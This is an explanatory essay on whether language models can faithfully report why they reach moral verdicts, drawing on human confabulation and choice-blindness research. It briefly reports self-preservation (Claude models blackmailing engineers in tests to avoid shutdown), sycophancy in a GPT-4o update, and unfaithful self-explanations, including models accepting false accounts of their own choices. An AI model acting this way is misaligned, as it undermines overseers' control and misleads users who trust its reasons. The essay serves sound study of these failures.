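# Can language models accurately report the origins of their own moral judgments?

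## What does it mean to report the origin of a moral judgment?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many people now ask these programs moral questions, such as whether it was wrong to miss a brother's wedding or whether a landlord behaved badly. The model replies with a verdict (its moral judgment on the case) and usually adds a self-explanation, its account of why it gave that verdict. It will also answer if a user asks where its values come from. Self-explanations and answers about values are both self-reports, meaning statements a model makes about itself. Self-reports tend to be fluent, but they may not be accurate. Researchers can test their accuracy by changing the prompt or the training and seeing what happens to the verdict.

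In an invented case, a woman reads her flatmate's diary because she is worried about him, learns that he has stopped taking his medication, and phones his parents. When she tells a language model the story herself, it mostly excuses her and explains that her intentions were good. When the model gets the same facts in the third person, it blames her more often. Some months earlier, its developers had fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples) using ratings from people who liked answers that agreed with them. The mild verdict may well have come from her intentions, from the fact that she was the one talking, and from the ratings, in different senses of "come from". The model's explanation covers only the first.

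The difference matters to both auditors and users. Auditors, who check models for bias or bad aims, would save a lot of work if they could read a model's reasons and trust them. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introspective Coupling* that reasons which causally track behavior would let auditors and users anticipate a model's decisions, debug them and contest them. Reasons that don't track behavior can hide the bias an auditor is looking for. They can also mislead users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that people have come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, as the woman with the diary does. If she believes that her intentions decided the model's verdict, she will expect her flatmate's sister to get the same answer from the same model, and may quote the verdict in a family quarrel as if it were impartial. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy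 (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, call the result of convincing but wrong explanations "unsupported confidence".

### How a model comes by moral tendencies

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they feed a network a huge amount of human writing and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts that writing well. The writing is full of blame, excuses and advice, and the model learns these patterns even though nobody installs a moral code at this stage.

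Those patterns can outlast later training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why some of Anthropic's Claude models had blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Their explanation is that safety training had covered mostly ordinary chat, so in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them to expect of an AI, probably in large part from science fiction. When they trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories in which AIs behave well, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. This is good evidence that stories can change such a tendency, but weaker evidence that stories created it.

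Post-training follows pretraining, and OpenAI describes it in two steps. Developers first fine-tune the model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, the developers' reward signals rate them, and an update makes high-rated responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The last signal links the invented case to a real one. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fueled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

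Ratings can also come from a model that follows a written text. Anthropic trains its models on a constitution, a written statement of the values it wants them to have. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses this statement to produce training material: documents that teach its content, conversations where it might apply, responses that fit it, and rankings of possible responses.

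*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) examined which of these stages most affects a model's values by saving copies of models throughout post-training and asking each copy questions on contested topics. Fine-tuning caused most of the change, and did so early. After fine-tuning on real chatbot conversations, one small Llama model became much more likely to take a neutral line on immigration. The probability rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak in the first tenth of the training steps. When fine-tuned on a synthetic dataset instead, the same model leaned toward supporting immigration. Later training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers seldom changed the models' stances, apparently because both answers in a standard pair express much the same values. This training could shift a model when the researchers built pairs with a clear contrast in values.

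A model's values also don't simply match the data it was trained on. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers from two opposed groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in eleven proportions ranging from all of one to all of the other. On questions that the training covered, models answering directly leaned further toward the larger group than the data did. A second round of fine-tuning on a balanced mix removed an existing preference, but training on answer pairs from a balanced mix left it nearly intact. Smaller models trained on the output of models with such a preference acquired it too, even when that output contained no explicit opinion questions. A model can therefore get a value from data in which a reader would see no sign of it.

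### Three things "origin" can mean

A cause, in most of this research, is something without which the result would have been different. The matching experiment is the removal test: take one item out of the prompt and check whether the answer changes. Guo and colleagues write *x* for the full prompt, *C* for the cue under suspicion and *x*∖*C* for the prompt without it. The cue counts as influential if the model answers *x* and *x*∖*C* differently. Since a model may give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, one can also compare rates over many runs:

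effect of *C* = P(blame | *x*) − P(blame | *x*∖*C*)

Researchers can easily delete a sentence from a story, but not its narrator, since every story has some point of view. Instead, they swap one narrator for another and keep the rest fixed. They usually work with posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers to judge them. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) uses one prompt to turn the poster into "Person A", with instructions to "keep every material fact" and add none. It uses a second prompt to check only whether the two answers assign fault for the act in the same way, ignoring differences such as a warmer opening or extra advice. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar rewriting template, which also requires nearly the same length. Without these precautions, the rewrite might drop the woman's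 worry about her flatmate, and we couldn't then attribute a harsher verdict to the change of narrator.

It also matters exactly which text is removed. In their main text, Guo and colleagues describe the cue in their Reddit experiment as a first- or third-person framing of the story. But according to their appendix, the cue they removed is a one-sentence instruction to read a Reddit post and decide whether the person is at fault. If the verdict changes when this sentence is removed, that shows the sentence had an influence, but it shows little about the effect of who tells the story.

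These invented figures illustrate how the diary case might look after such tests. They give the share of runs in which the model blames the woman.

| Version of the story | With the agreeable ratings in training | Same training without them |
|---|---|---|
| First person, her worry stated | 20% | 50% |
| Third person, her worry stated | 50% | 50% |
| First person, her worry deleted | 60% | 90% |
| Third person, her worry deleted | 90% | 90% |

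"Origin" can mean a case feature, which is something in the prompt that may change the verdict. A report that names a case feature is true if changing that feature changes the verdict. By this standard, the left-hand column shows two origins. Deleting the sentence about her worry raises the blame by 40 points, and moving the story into the third person raises it by 30.

"Origin" can also mean a standing value, a tendency to give some consideration more or less importance that is stored in the model's weights and so persists across conversations. "I give a lot of weight to intentions" reports a standing value, and no single case can establish it. The report is true if good intentions soften the model's verdicts across many different stories, but it explains the diary verdict only if the tendency also affected that verdict. The model in the example is also lenient toward whoever is speaking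 to it, a standing value it is less likely to mention unprompted.

The third sense concerns the training source, which is the data, feedback or training stage that gave the model a standing value. A report of a training source is true if the same training without that source would have produced a model without that value. In the right-hand column, the gap between narrators disappears, so the agreeable ratings were the source of the leniency toward speakers. The effect of stated worry is still 40 points, so the ratings were not the source of the weight the model gives to intentions.

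Filling in the right-hand column requires training a second model, which researchers do with small models but outsiders can't do with commercial ones. Even the developer may be unsure of the cause. OpenAI had the full record of its April update, but wrote only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, "may have played a part" together. If the people who ran the training can't give a more certain account, a model's confident claim about its own training needs some other support.

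That episode also shows a weakness in the removal test. Suppose a first-person story and a tearful closing line are each enough to produce a lenient verdict. Removing either one alone leaves the verdict unchanged, so the test suggests that neither mattered, even though together they determined the verdict. Varying features together as well as one at a time addresses this problem. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object for much the same reason to tests that vary one concept at a time, because such tests miss how considerations interact.

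### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it names what really caused the answer, and plausible if it sounds right to a reader. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, credits the distinction to a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg. Neither property guarantees the other. "Her intentions were good" is highly plausible, because people do excuse one another for that reason, but it may not be faithful. "You told the story yourself" would be a faithful explanation in the diary case, even though it is a very bad reason to excuse someone.

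It makes little sense to call a model's explanation of a moral judgment faithful or unfaithful without saying which origin one means. For example, "her intentions were good" correctly identifies one feature of the case, the woman's stated worry, and the standing value behind it, but omits the effect of her telling the story herself. If she asks whether a third-person account would have received the same verdict and the model says yes, it falsely denies that effect. If the model adds that it learned to weigh intentions from human ratings, it is wrong about the training source, though the value it describes is real. A model may also correctly say that training on ratings has made it too agreeable, then wrongly deny that this affected its verdict on her.

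Mayne and colleagues found a similar real case. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it kept straight and four women if it swerved. The model kept straight and explained that with equal numbers it would follow a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model should have kept straight again under that principle, but it swerved into the men. The principle is respectable, and a reader who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt the model's explanation.

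Their standard of faithfulness differs a little from removal. They count an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related cases. This has the advantage of testing whether explanations serve the purpose people want them for. It is also looser, because a stated reason can help with prediction merely by correlating with the real cause, and an outsider who had studied the model might supply an equally useful one. Meeting this standard therefore doesn't show that a model has privileged access, meaning knowledge of itself that no such outsider could match.

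People also give sincere but false accounts of their reasons, which psychologists call confabulation. With language models, however, developers may be selecting for plausible errors. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that the demand for friendly, convincing explanations may make them less faithful. The raters in the diary example, for instance, can reward an explanation for sounding right but cannot tell whether it is.

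### Before the verdict, after it, and in general

It also matters when the model gives its account. Many models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the final answer. The model uses this text as input when it writes the answer, so the reasoning can be a cause of the verdict. Researchers can test whether it is by cutting or altering the reasoning. Even if it is a cause, the reasoning may leave out others.

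An explanation that a model gives after its answer comes too late to have caused that answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that genuine introspection is unlikely, because the model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction, without access to information about that process. Experiments could count against this argument about mechanism. The same paper adds that asking a model to explain its judgment may change the judgment.

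General self-descriptions, such as "I try to be fair to everyone involved", are not about any particular case. They can accurately describe a model's standing values or its training, but the model may also have learned the sentence separately from the behavior. Kutasov and colleagues describe this as a key risk of their own method, since a model may memorize the constitution without internalizing it. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say that training may leave models with flawed values, "possibly without even being aware of this themselves".

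Wording alone can change how a model describes itself. Szeider gave four leading models an impossible task and had them rate their distress from 1 to 7 at every step. After they used a tool whose description promised to restore "equilibrium", the ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, though the tool did not help with the task. Szeider leaves open whether the reports were unfaithful or whether the description had changed an internal state that the reports tracked correctly. Moral self-descriptions might not behave like distress ratings, but the same ambiguity applies to them.

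In the diary case, the accounts could easily disagree. The model might note in its chain of thought that the user sounds upset and needs reassurance, but cite her intentions in its explanation and describe itself as impartial. Only the note would suggest that the narrator influenced the judgment, and the woman would never see it in an app that hides the chain of thought.

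## How well do people know why they judged as they did?

Psychologists studied how accurately people report the reasons for their judgments long before anyone could study this in language models, and the methods are much the same. The human results are a natural comparison for models because models learned to give reasons largely from human writing.

### Stockings and outside observers

In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published *Telling More Than We Can Know*. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) calls it perhaps the most cited article in the recent history of consciousness studies. In one experiment, Nisbett and Wilson posed as consumer researchers in a store and asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People picked the rightmost pair almost four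 times as often as the leftmost, possibly because shoppers like to look at everything before choosing. When the researchers asked why they had chosen that pair, nobody mentioned position. When asked about position directly, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice. *The malleability of political attitudes* (Strandberg, 2020) points out that a listener who didn't know the experiment's design would have had no reason to doubt what these shoppers said.

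People also name factors that had no effect. In another experiment, students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise made no detectable difference to their ratings of the film, yet 55% of the students said it had lowered at least one rating.

Nisbett and Wilson explained both errors in the same way. A person asked for a reason works out what would plausibly lead anyone to judge as she did, rather than looking back at the process that produced her judgment. Noise is a plausible reason for disliking a film, but a place on a table is not a plausible reason for liking stockings. If this is right, someone who only hears a description of the situation should come up with the same reasons.

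In earlier research on helping, Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people who overheard what sounded like a seizure were less likely to help when more people could hear it. Participants denied that the others had influenced them, no matter how the researchers phrased the question. People who were only told about the experiment also predicted that other bystanders would make no difference.

To test the idea quantitatively, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows then had women read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis center. They varied five factors: whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled coffee during the interview, or had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet the applicant. The readers judged the applicant on four qualities and said how much each factor had affected each judgment. Observers who never saw the file guessed how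 such factors would affect their own judgments. The researchers could compute the true effects because they had decided who read which version. The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

| Judgment | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
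| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

The readers accurately reported what influenced their judgments of intelligence, but the guesses of observers, who had nothing to introspect about, also correlated .98 with the true effects. It is common knowledge that good grades make a person seem clever, and knowing this is enough to produce an accurate report. Because accuracy alone can't show whether someone has introspected or just repeated a common belief, Nisbett and Wilson proposed to speak of awareness only where a person's report is more accurate than an observer's.

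The idea comes partly from Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, that people often learn what they think by observing what they do, as a stranger would. For example, a man who notices himself taking a second helping concludes that he must have been hungry. Bem argued that if a stranger would give the same account, we needn't assume the man has any special source of knowledge.

Showing that participants needn't introspect to give these answers doesn't show that they can't, as critics pointed out. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that the test is confounded because it treats similarity between participants and observers as evidence against access. Two people can reach the same answer by different routes, one by remembering and the other by guessing well. The correlations are also less reliable than they look, because each compares group averages and rests on only five factors.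 Averaging would hide a reader who knew that, unlike most people, she was put off by the spilled coffee. Critics who reanalyzed the data found signs that the readers had some access to their own reasons. According to Johansson and colleagues, the debate then stalled because nobody could agree on what "introspective access" was or how it should show up in a report.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a different objection to the stocking example, arguing that skeptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper may know that she compared four pairs and chose the last, and be ignorant only of why it seemed best. This seems a fair defense of introspection in general, but it doesn't help much with the question of origins, because the shopper was wrong about what made the last pair seem best.

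### Moral verdicts and the reasons for them

Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) that people mostly don't know the reasons for their moral judgments. In his social intuitionist model, a situation triggers a quick feeling of approval or disapproval, the verdict follows from the feeling, and reasoning starts afterwards, mainly to justify the verdict to other people. The model is "social" because other people's arguments and reactions can change someone's feelings. Haidt thought private reasoning could also change a verdict, but only rarely.

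Haidt's best-known evidence is moral dumbfounding, in which people keep a moral judgment after running out of reasons for it. He and his colleagues told students about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students called it wrong. When they mentioned the danger of inbreeding or emotional harm, the interviewer reminded them that the siblings had used contraception and suffered no emotional harm. Many then gave up these reasons but said they just knew it was wrong, though they couldn't explain why.

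This is a sort of removal test carried out in conversation. If people believe the story has removed the risk of pregnancy and their verdict stays the same, the verdict can't have depended on that risk. But when Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, asked people whether they could believe that the night would have no bad consequences, many could not. Others held that incest is wrong whether or not it hurts anybody, which is a reason, even if an interviewer looking for harm won't accept it. Once the researchers set both groups aside, hardly anyone remained dumbfounded.

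McHugh and colleagues replied that agreeing with a principle when a researcher offers it is an easy test of having a reason. They asked whether people could state the principle themselves and whether they applied it elsewhere, such as to contact sports, which also carry a risk of harm. Many who had appealed to harm did not apply it there, and dumbfounding reappeared under this stricter test. The dispute is partly about what counts as having a reason. Royzman and colleagues have shown that the Julie and Mark interviews overstate how often people judge without one, since a person who disbelieves the story isn't being irrational, but McHugh and colleagues have shown that a reason someone endorses may still not be what led to their judgment.

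In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) wrote pairs of dilemmas that differed in a single respect, so that different verdicts would reveal a rule, and then asked participants to justify the difference. Participants followed three rules: they judged harm by action worse than harm by omission, harm by physical contact worse than harm without it, and harm used as a means to an end worse than harm foreseen as a side effect. Most could state the rule about action, but only about a third could adequately explain the rule about means and side effects.

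In the terms used for models, these rules are standing values, and people can report some of theirs but not others. Even a correct report may not come from introspection. A participant with two nearly identical stories in front of her can find the rule about action by comparing the texts, and a stranger who saw her verdicts could do the same.

People may also settle on a principle after they have reached their verdict. *The Motivated Use of Moral Principles* (Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues, 2009) asked participants whether it was right to sacrifice one man to save a hundred people. The man was called either Tyrone Payton or Chip Ellsworth III, names chosen to suggest a Black man and a white man. Liberal participants were more willing to endorse the sacrifice, and the principle behind it, when the man was Chip. Conservatives showed a comparable shift in a story about civilian deaths in war,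 depending on whether the victims were Iraqi or American. Few people would defend a principle that applied to Chip but not to Tyrone, yet a participant who read only one version could sincerely cite the number of lives saved. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern in the swerving car case, where it gave a respectable principle for its verdict but reversed the verdict when the sexes were swapped.

Training in ethics doesn't seem to prevent this. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave professional philosophers and other people a series of dilemmas in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as anyone else's. It also affected which general principles they endorsed at the end, including the doctrine of double effect, the rule about means and side effects that most of Cushman's earlier participants couldn't put into words. A philosopher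 who says her verdicts follow from that doctrine may instead have reached a verdict because of the order of the cases, then endorsed the doctrine because it fitted that verdict.

### Swapping the choice

All these experiments show that position, a name, or an order had an effect across a group, but not which individuals it affected. A woman who chose the rightmost stockings might have chosen them wherever they were placed. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues at Lund University wanted to be certain that a particular person's explanation did not describe their original choice. They used a conjuring trick, and they call the effect it revealed choice blindness.

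In the first version, from 2005, the experimenter holds up photographs of two women and asks the participant which she finds more attractive. Each photograph hides a card showing the other woman's face. After the participant points to her choice, the experimenter lays the cards face down and slides one across the table, using a sleeve to cover the switch. The participant picks up the face she rejected, and the experimenter asks why she chose it.

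Each participant saw fifteen pairs of faces, and in three of them the experimenters switched the chosen face for the other one. Johansson and colleagues report that participants caught no more than 26% of the switches, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed off. In the remaining cases, they explained why they preferred the face they had been handed. Strandberg adds that almost all of them had said, before learning of the trick, that they would notice such a switch.

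People sounded much the same when explaining a choice they hadn't made as when explaining one they had. Raters scored the reports for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which were which, and the researchers found no difference. They then collected a new set from 80 people, which left 163 explanations of switched choices and 228 of real ones. They compared these by word counts and by a statistical method that places texts near each other when they use related words, and again found very few differences. For example, one participant who had been given the wrong face said, "it is the eyes, I like big eyes", which would also have been a good explanation for choosing the original face.

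The comparison shows that fluency, detail and confidence don't indicate that an explanation is true, at least for choices like these. It doesn't show that the ordinary explanations are invented too. People have a limited stock of things to say about faces, so a true memory and a fabrication could both produce a remark about eyes.

To study moral opinions, the Lund group built a survey whose statements changed after people had rated them. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave 160 people in a park a clipboard with twelve statements to rate from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). Half rated general principles, and the other half rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism. Some statements on the first page were printed on a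 lightly glued slip of paper, which covered versions with the opposite meaning. When participants folded the page behind the clipboard to continue, the slip stuck to a stronger patch of glue and came off the page. When they turned back, their original ratings appeared beside the reversed statements. A participant who had agreed that monitoring should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted.

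The experimenter asked each participant to read out three of their answers, two of which had been reversed. The experimenter then summed up each position aloud ("so you do agree that...") and asked for the participant's reasons. Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, usually by saying that they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversal.

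The results count against the explanation that people accepted the reversals only because they were polite or didn't much care. The accepted reversals had moved their answers by 4.4 points on average on a nine-point scale, so most of the original answers were not lukewarm. People missed nearly a third of the reversals even when their original rating was at the very end of the scale. Those who described their moral convictions as strong noticed no more reversals than the others did.

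Three raters unanimously judged that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes before. The raters read transcripts of the explanations, with every mention of the rating removed, and estimated each speaker's position. For accepted reversals, their estimates correlated at .71 with the reversed rating, slightly higher than the .59 correlation for unaltered answers.

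This result fits Haidt's claim that people produce moral arguments on demand, since participants defended positions they hadn't taken. But as Hall and colleagues point out, it fits poorly with his claim that gut feelings produce moral judgments, because the reversed answer should then have felt wrong. *Is the Emotional Dog Blind to Its Choices?* tried to reconcile the result with Haidt's model. Participants judged whether certain acts were wrong, then later reread some of the descriptions and were shown the opposite of their original verdict. Half saw the false verdict while rereading, and half saw it only afterwards, when the description should already have revived their intuition. Haidt's model predicts that the second group would reject more of the false verdicts, but the groups did not differ. This single null result doesn't show that intuitions are absent. They may just be too weak,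 or too easily overridden by reasoning, to make people notice the reversal.

### Does the new opinion last?

In the park, the researchers revealed the trick straight away, but Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues waited a week in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018). They had 140 people rate twelve political proposals from 0 to 100 on a tablet. The tablet then displayed four of the answers for review, two of which it had moved to the other side of the midpoint. Half the participants only had to read out each answer and say what it meant, while the other half also had to explain it. Anyone could change an answer by pressing a button. Everybody rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 232 people.

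In both experiments, participants let about half of the altered answers stand. In the first, 73% of the answers they let stand were still on the wrong side of the midpoint a few minutes later, and 41% were there after a week. In the second, the figures were 67% and 47%. For answers the tablet had not altered, the figures were between 11% and 17%.

Those percentages exaggerate the effect somewhat. People who let an altered answer stand tended to hold weaker opinions, which cross the midpoint more easily. It is cleaner to compare all altered answers, including those people caught, with all unaltered ones, because the answers were altered at random. By this measure, the false feedback moved opinions by 12 or 13 points within minutes, and by roughly 5 points after a week in the first experiment and 7 in the second. Even these smaller shifts are surprising for a single mistaken belief about a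 survey answer.

Strandberg and colleagues stress that giving reasons made the change bigger. When people accepted an altered answer, those who had explained themselves moved about 10 points further than those who had only read the answer out. This would mean that confabulation can help create an opinion as well as misdescribe one. But people who had to explain themselves also caught a few more of the alterations, so those in this group who still accepted one may have been unusually persuadable. Across all altered answers, caught or not, the extra shift from giving reasons was only about 3 points and not statistically significant in either experiment. People who talked for longer about an accepted answer also did not change more.

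### Were they wrong, or had they changed their minds?

Philosophers have pointed out that "she gave reasons for a choice she didn't make" is only one way to describe what happens. A participant might mark that internet monitoring should be forbidden, then argue a few minutes later that the state needs it to stop terrorists. If this is a choice error, she still opposes monitoring but has lost track of her own opinion. If it is a choice change, seeing the altered page has made her favor monitoring, so she reports her current opinion correctly and is mistaken only in thinking she held it all along.

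There are good reasons to accept choice change. We normally believe people who tell us what they think and can give reasons for it, and we don't treat a change of mind as a failure of self-knowledge. Participants in the Lund experiments also kept some of the new attitude for a week, which would be odd if they had merely misspoken. But the shifts shrank over that week, which suggests that the old opinions had not gone away entirely. Probably people sometimes adopt the new opinion and sometimes keep the old one, and perhaps the same person can do both.

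This distinction matters less for the question of origins than it seems. On either reading, the participant doesn't know that a slip of paper is responsible for what she is saying. Under choice change, she does know what she thinks, but still not why she thinks it. The distinction does mean, though, that choice blindness and the stockings shouldn't be treated as the same phenomenon. The shoppers knew which pair they had chosen and were wrong about the cause. The people with the clipboard may have been wrong about the choice itself, and the experiment provides no direct evidence about what caused their original opinion.

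Another objection is that some people notice more than they report. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues ran an online choice blindness experiment before an Argentine presidential election (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017). They showed people four of their own political answers, two of which had been moved across the midpoint, asked how confident they were in each, and then asked whether they wanted to change it. Of the 816 people who changed neither of the altered answers, 60% were less confident in both of those than in both of the genuine ones. If the alterations had made no difference to confidence, about one person in six would have shown that pattern by chance.

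Part of this difference in confidence arises because the altered answers were always close to the middle of the scale, and people are less sure of lukewarm opinions. But when Rieznik and colleagues compared them only with genuine answers that were equally lukewarm, confidence was still lower for the altered answers, at about 74 out of 100 compared with 80. Some trace of the original opinion therefore seems to survive and affect how sure people feel, but not what they say. The effect on behavior was also limited. After the survey, the researchers told participants that their answers put them closer to the candidate they opposed, but hardly any more of them switched candidates than in a group whose answers were unaltered.

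*The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence against the idea that participants in choice blindness experiments notice the swap and play along to please the experimenter. It cites several studies that found no link between choice blindness and a wish to look good. It also reports an experiment in which 80 people chose between two faces on a screen by moving a cursor to the one they preferred, after playing-card backs had covered both. When the program secretly swapped the faces, people accepted the wrong one 77% of the time. In another condition, the program swapped the faces and also dragged the cursor to the wrong side, so people ended up with the face they wanted. They rejected it 59% of the time, and said they were very confident in doing so.

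Participants who merely wanted to be agreeable would have had no reason to reject the face they had actually chosen. They seem to have inferred their choice from their own movement, reasoning that the face couldn't be their choice because the cursor had gone to the wrong place. This is roughly what Bem's theory would predict, and it suggests that choice blindness is less a matter of inattention than a reasonable inference from misleading evidence. The inference is reasonable because, outside the laboratory, people nearly always end up with what they chose.

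### When people do know their reasons

People have done badly in the studies so far, partly because the researchers were looking for failures. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged picking situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also thought that people would do well wherever their culture or profession teaches explicit rules for a judgment. They cited research on clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, whose accounts of how they weighed the evidence at least partly matched their actual decisions.

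Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied common choices between options that differ in several respects, such as homes to rent or movies to watch. Across five studies, people made choices and then reported how they thought they had chosen. The researchers inferred each person's decision process by fitting computational models to their choices, allowing for different strategies, and compared the result with the person's report. This method avoids the crisis-center study's problem with averages because it checks each person's report against their own behavior. Unlike in the earlier comparison with outsiders, people described their own choices more accurately than informed observers did. The researchers concluded that people often know how they made a choice.

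This is the strongest evidence here for real self-knowledge, since it passes the test that Nisbett and Wilson set. It can be consistent with their stocking result. Someone choosing a flat deliberately trades off rent against size, whereas no shopper deliberately weighs the left side of a table against the right. People may have fairly good access to the considerations they attend to, but very little to influences they would never think of as considerations.

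None of these studies tested whether that carries over to moral judgment. If it does, we would expect people in the diary case, too, to report some influences on their judgment accurately and miss others. Suppose the flatmate's sister hears the story and mostly excuses the woman. She may report quite accurately how much weight she gave to good intentions, but she is less likely to know that she would have been harsher if somebody else had told her the story.

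### What a fair test needs

To find out, an experimenter would have to control the cause. She could randomly assign people to hear the story in the first or third person, and vary the good intentions in the same way. Without that control, she could judge the sister's answer only by whether it sounds right, which the choice blindness transcripts show is weak evidence. She should include at least one influence that people wouldn't guess, because anyone with common sense could pass a test made up entirely of plausible causes. She also has to confirm that each change had only the effect she intended. Julie and Mark's contraception removed the risk of harm from the story, but many readers still had that risk in mind.

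A difference between two groups shows that who narrated the story affected somebody's judgment, but not that it affected the sister's. To check her report, researchers would need her to judge many stories, some told by the people in them and some not, so they could measure her leniency toward narrators and compare it with her own account. This is awkward with people, because they remember earlier stories and start to suspect what the experimenter is after. A language model is in some ways a better subject, because researchers can give it the same case hundreds of times, each in a fresh conversation.

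The comparison also depends on how much the observer knows. Nisbett and Bellows gave their observers only a bare summary of each factor. If the readers had been more accurate than the observers, it might have been because they had seen the whole file, not because they had looked into their own minds. It would be fairer to compare the sister with a stranger who reads the same stories, sees her verdicts, and answers the same question about what influenced them. If the stranger does just as well, the sister may still have inside knowledge, but her report gives us no reason to think so. If the sister does reliably better, she must be drawing on something the stranger didn't have.

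## Do models notice when they are credited with a choice they did not make?

The Lund group's trick worked because people couldn't check what they had originally said. In the clipboard survey, the only written record was the page that the researchers had altered. A language model can usually check its earlier answer, because chat applications send it the whole conversation each time it replies. If a user falsely tells the model that it chose A, its original answer of B is still in the prompt.

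Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, points out that in an ordinary language model the text so far fixes the internal state. Suppose a user tells a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Researchers can make the model always pick its most likely next word until the user asks for the number, then let it pick at random. If it answers 7 in one run and 3 in another, it can't have already chosen 7 in the first, because the two runs were identical until it answered.

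The same is true of a verdict that a model gives without reasoning first. In the invented figures for the diary case, the model with agreeable ratings in its training blames the woman in 20% of first-person runs. Until the verdict, those runs are identical to the ones where it excuses her. Her worry and her role as narrator make blame unlikely, but only chance explains why the model blamed her in a particular run. If she asks why, it will probably give a reason anyway.

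Researchers have adapted choice blindness to models by lying to a model about what it wrote, by replacing what it wrote, and by replacing it while also altering the model's earlier internal activity. These methods produced quite different results.

### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested people before testing models. Fifty online workers read pairs of chatbot replies and picked the better reply in each. AI developers commonly pay for such choices and use them to build the reward signals for reinforcement learning. Each worker judged 20 pairs and had to justify some of the choices on a new page, which normally showed only the reply they had chosen. Four times, the page instead showed the reply they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

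The workers missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 workers missed all four of theirs. One had chosen a reply that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The justification page instead showed the other reply, which called Lucifer himself a planet, and the worker praised its "specific and accurate information". People in the clipboard survey missed only about half of the reversals. The workers probably did worse because they had no stake in these texts and could no longer see the two replies side by side.

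Some workers remembered more about their original choice than they reported. Wu found justifications that fitted the reply the worker had chosen, even though the page showed the other one. Nine workers who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Similarly, people in the Argentine survey did not correct altered answers but were less confident in them.

Wu argues that choice blindness makes human feedback an unreliable basis for training. It might, but these workers had already clicked on their preferred reply, so missing a swap didn't change the label they had given. Wu also trained reward models on deliberately flipped labels. Flipping about 16% of the labels halved the gap between a small model's scores for good and bad replies, and halving the gap in a larger model took about 33%. The experiment measures how much damage flipped labels would do, not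 how often choice blindness flips them.

Wu then gave 200 pairs of replies to each of fifteen models from eight companies. The model picked the better reply in each pair and explained its choice. If it had picked B, Wu answered, "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked it to elaborate. In a control condition, Wu used the same words with the correct letter. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

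In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of 100 false claims about its choices. In the exchange where it accepted the false claim, it had chosen B and called A "unhelpful and repetitive". Wu then credited it with choosing A. Although its original reasons were still in the prompt, a few lines above, the model explained that A "stays focused, clear, and relevant" and that B went off on a confusing tangent.

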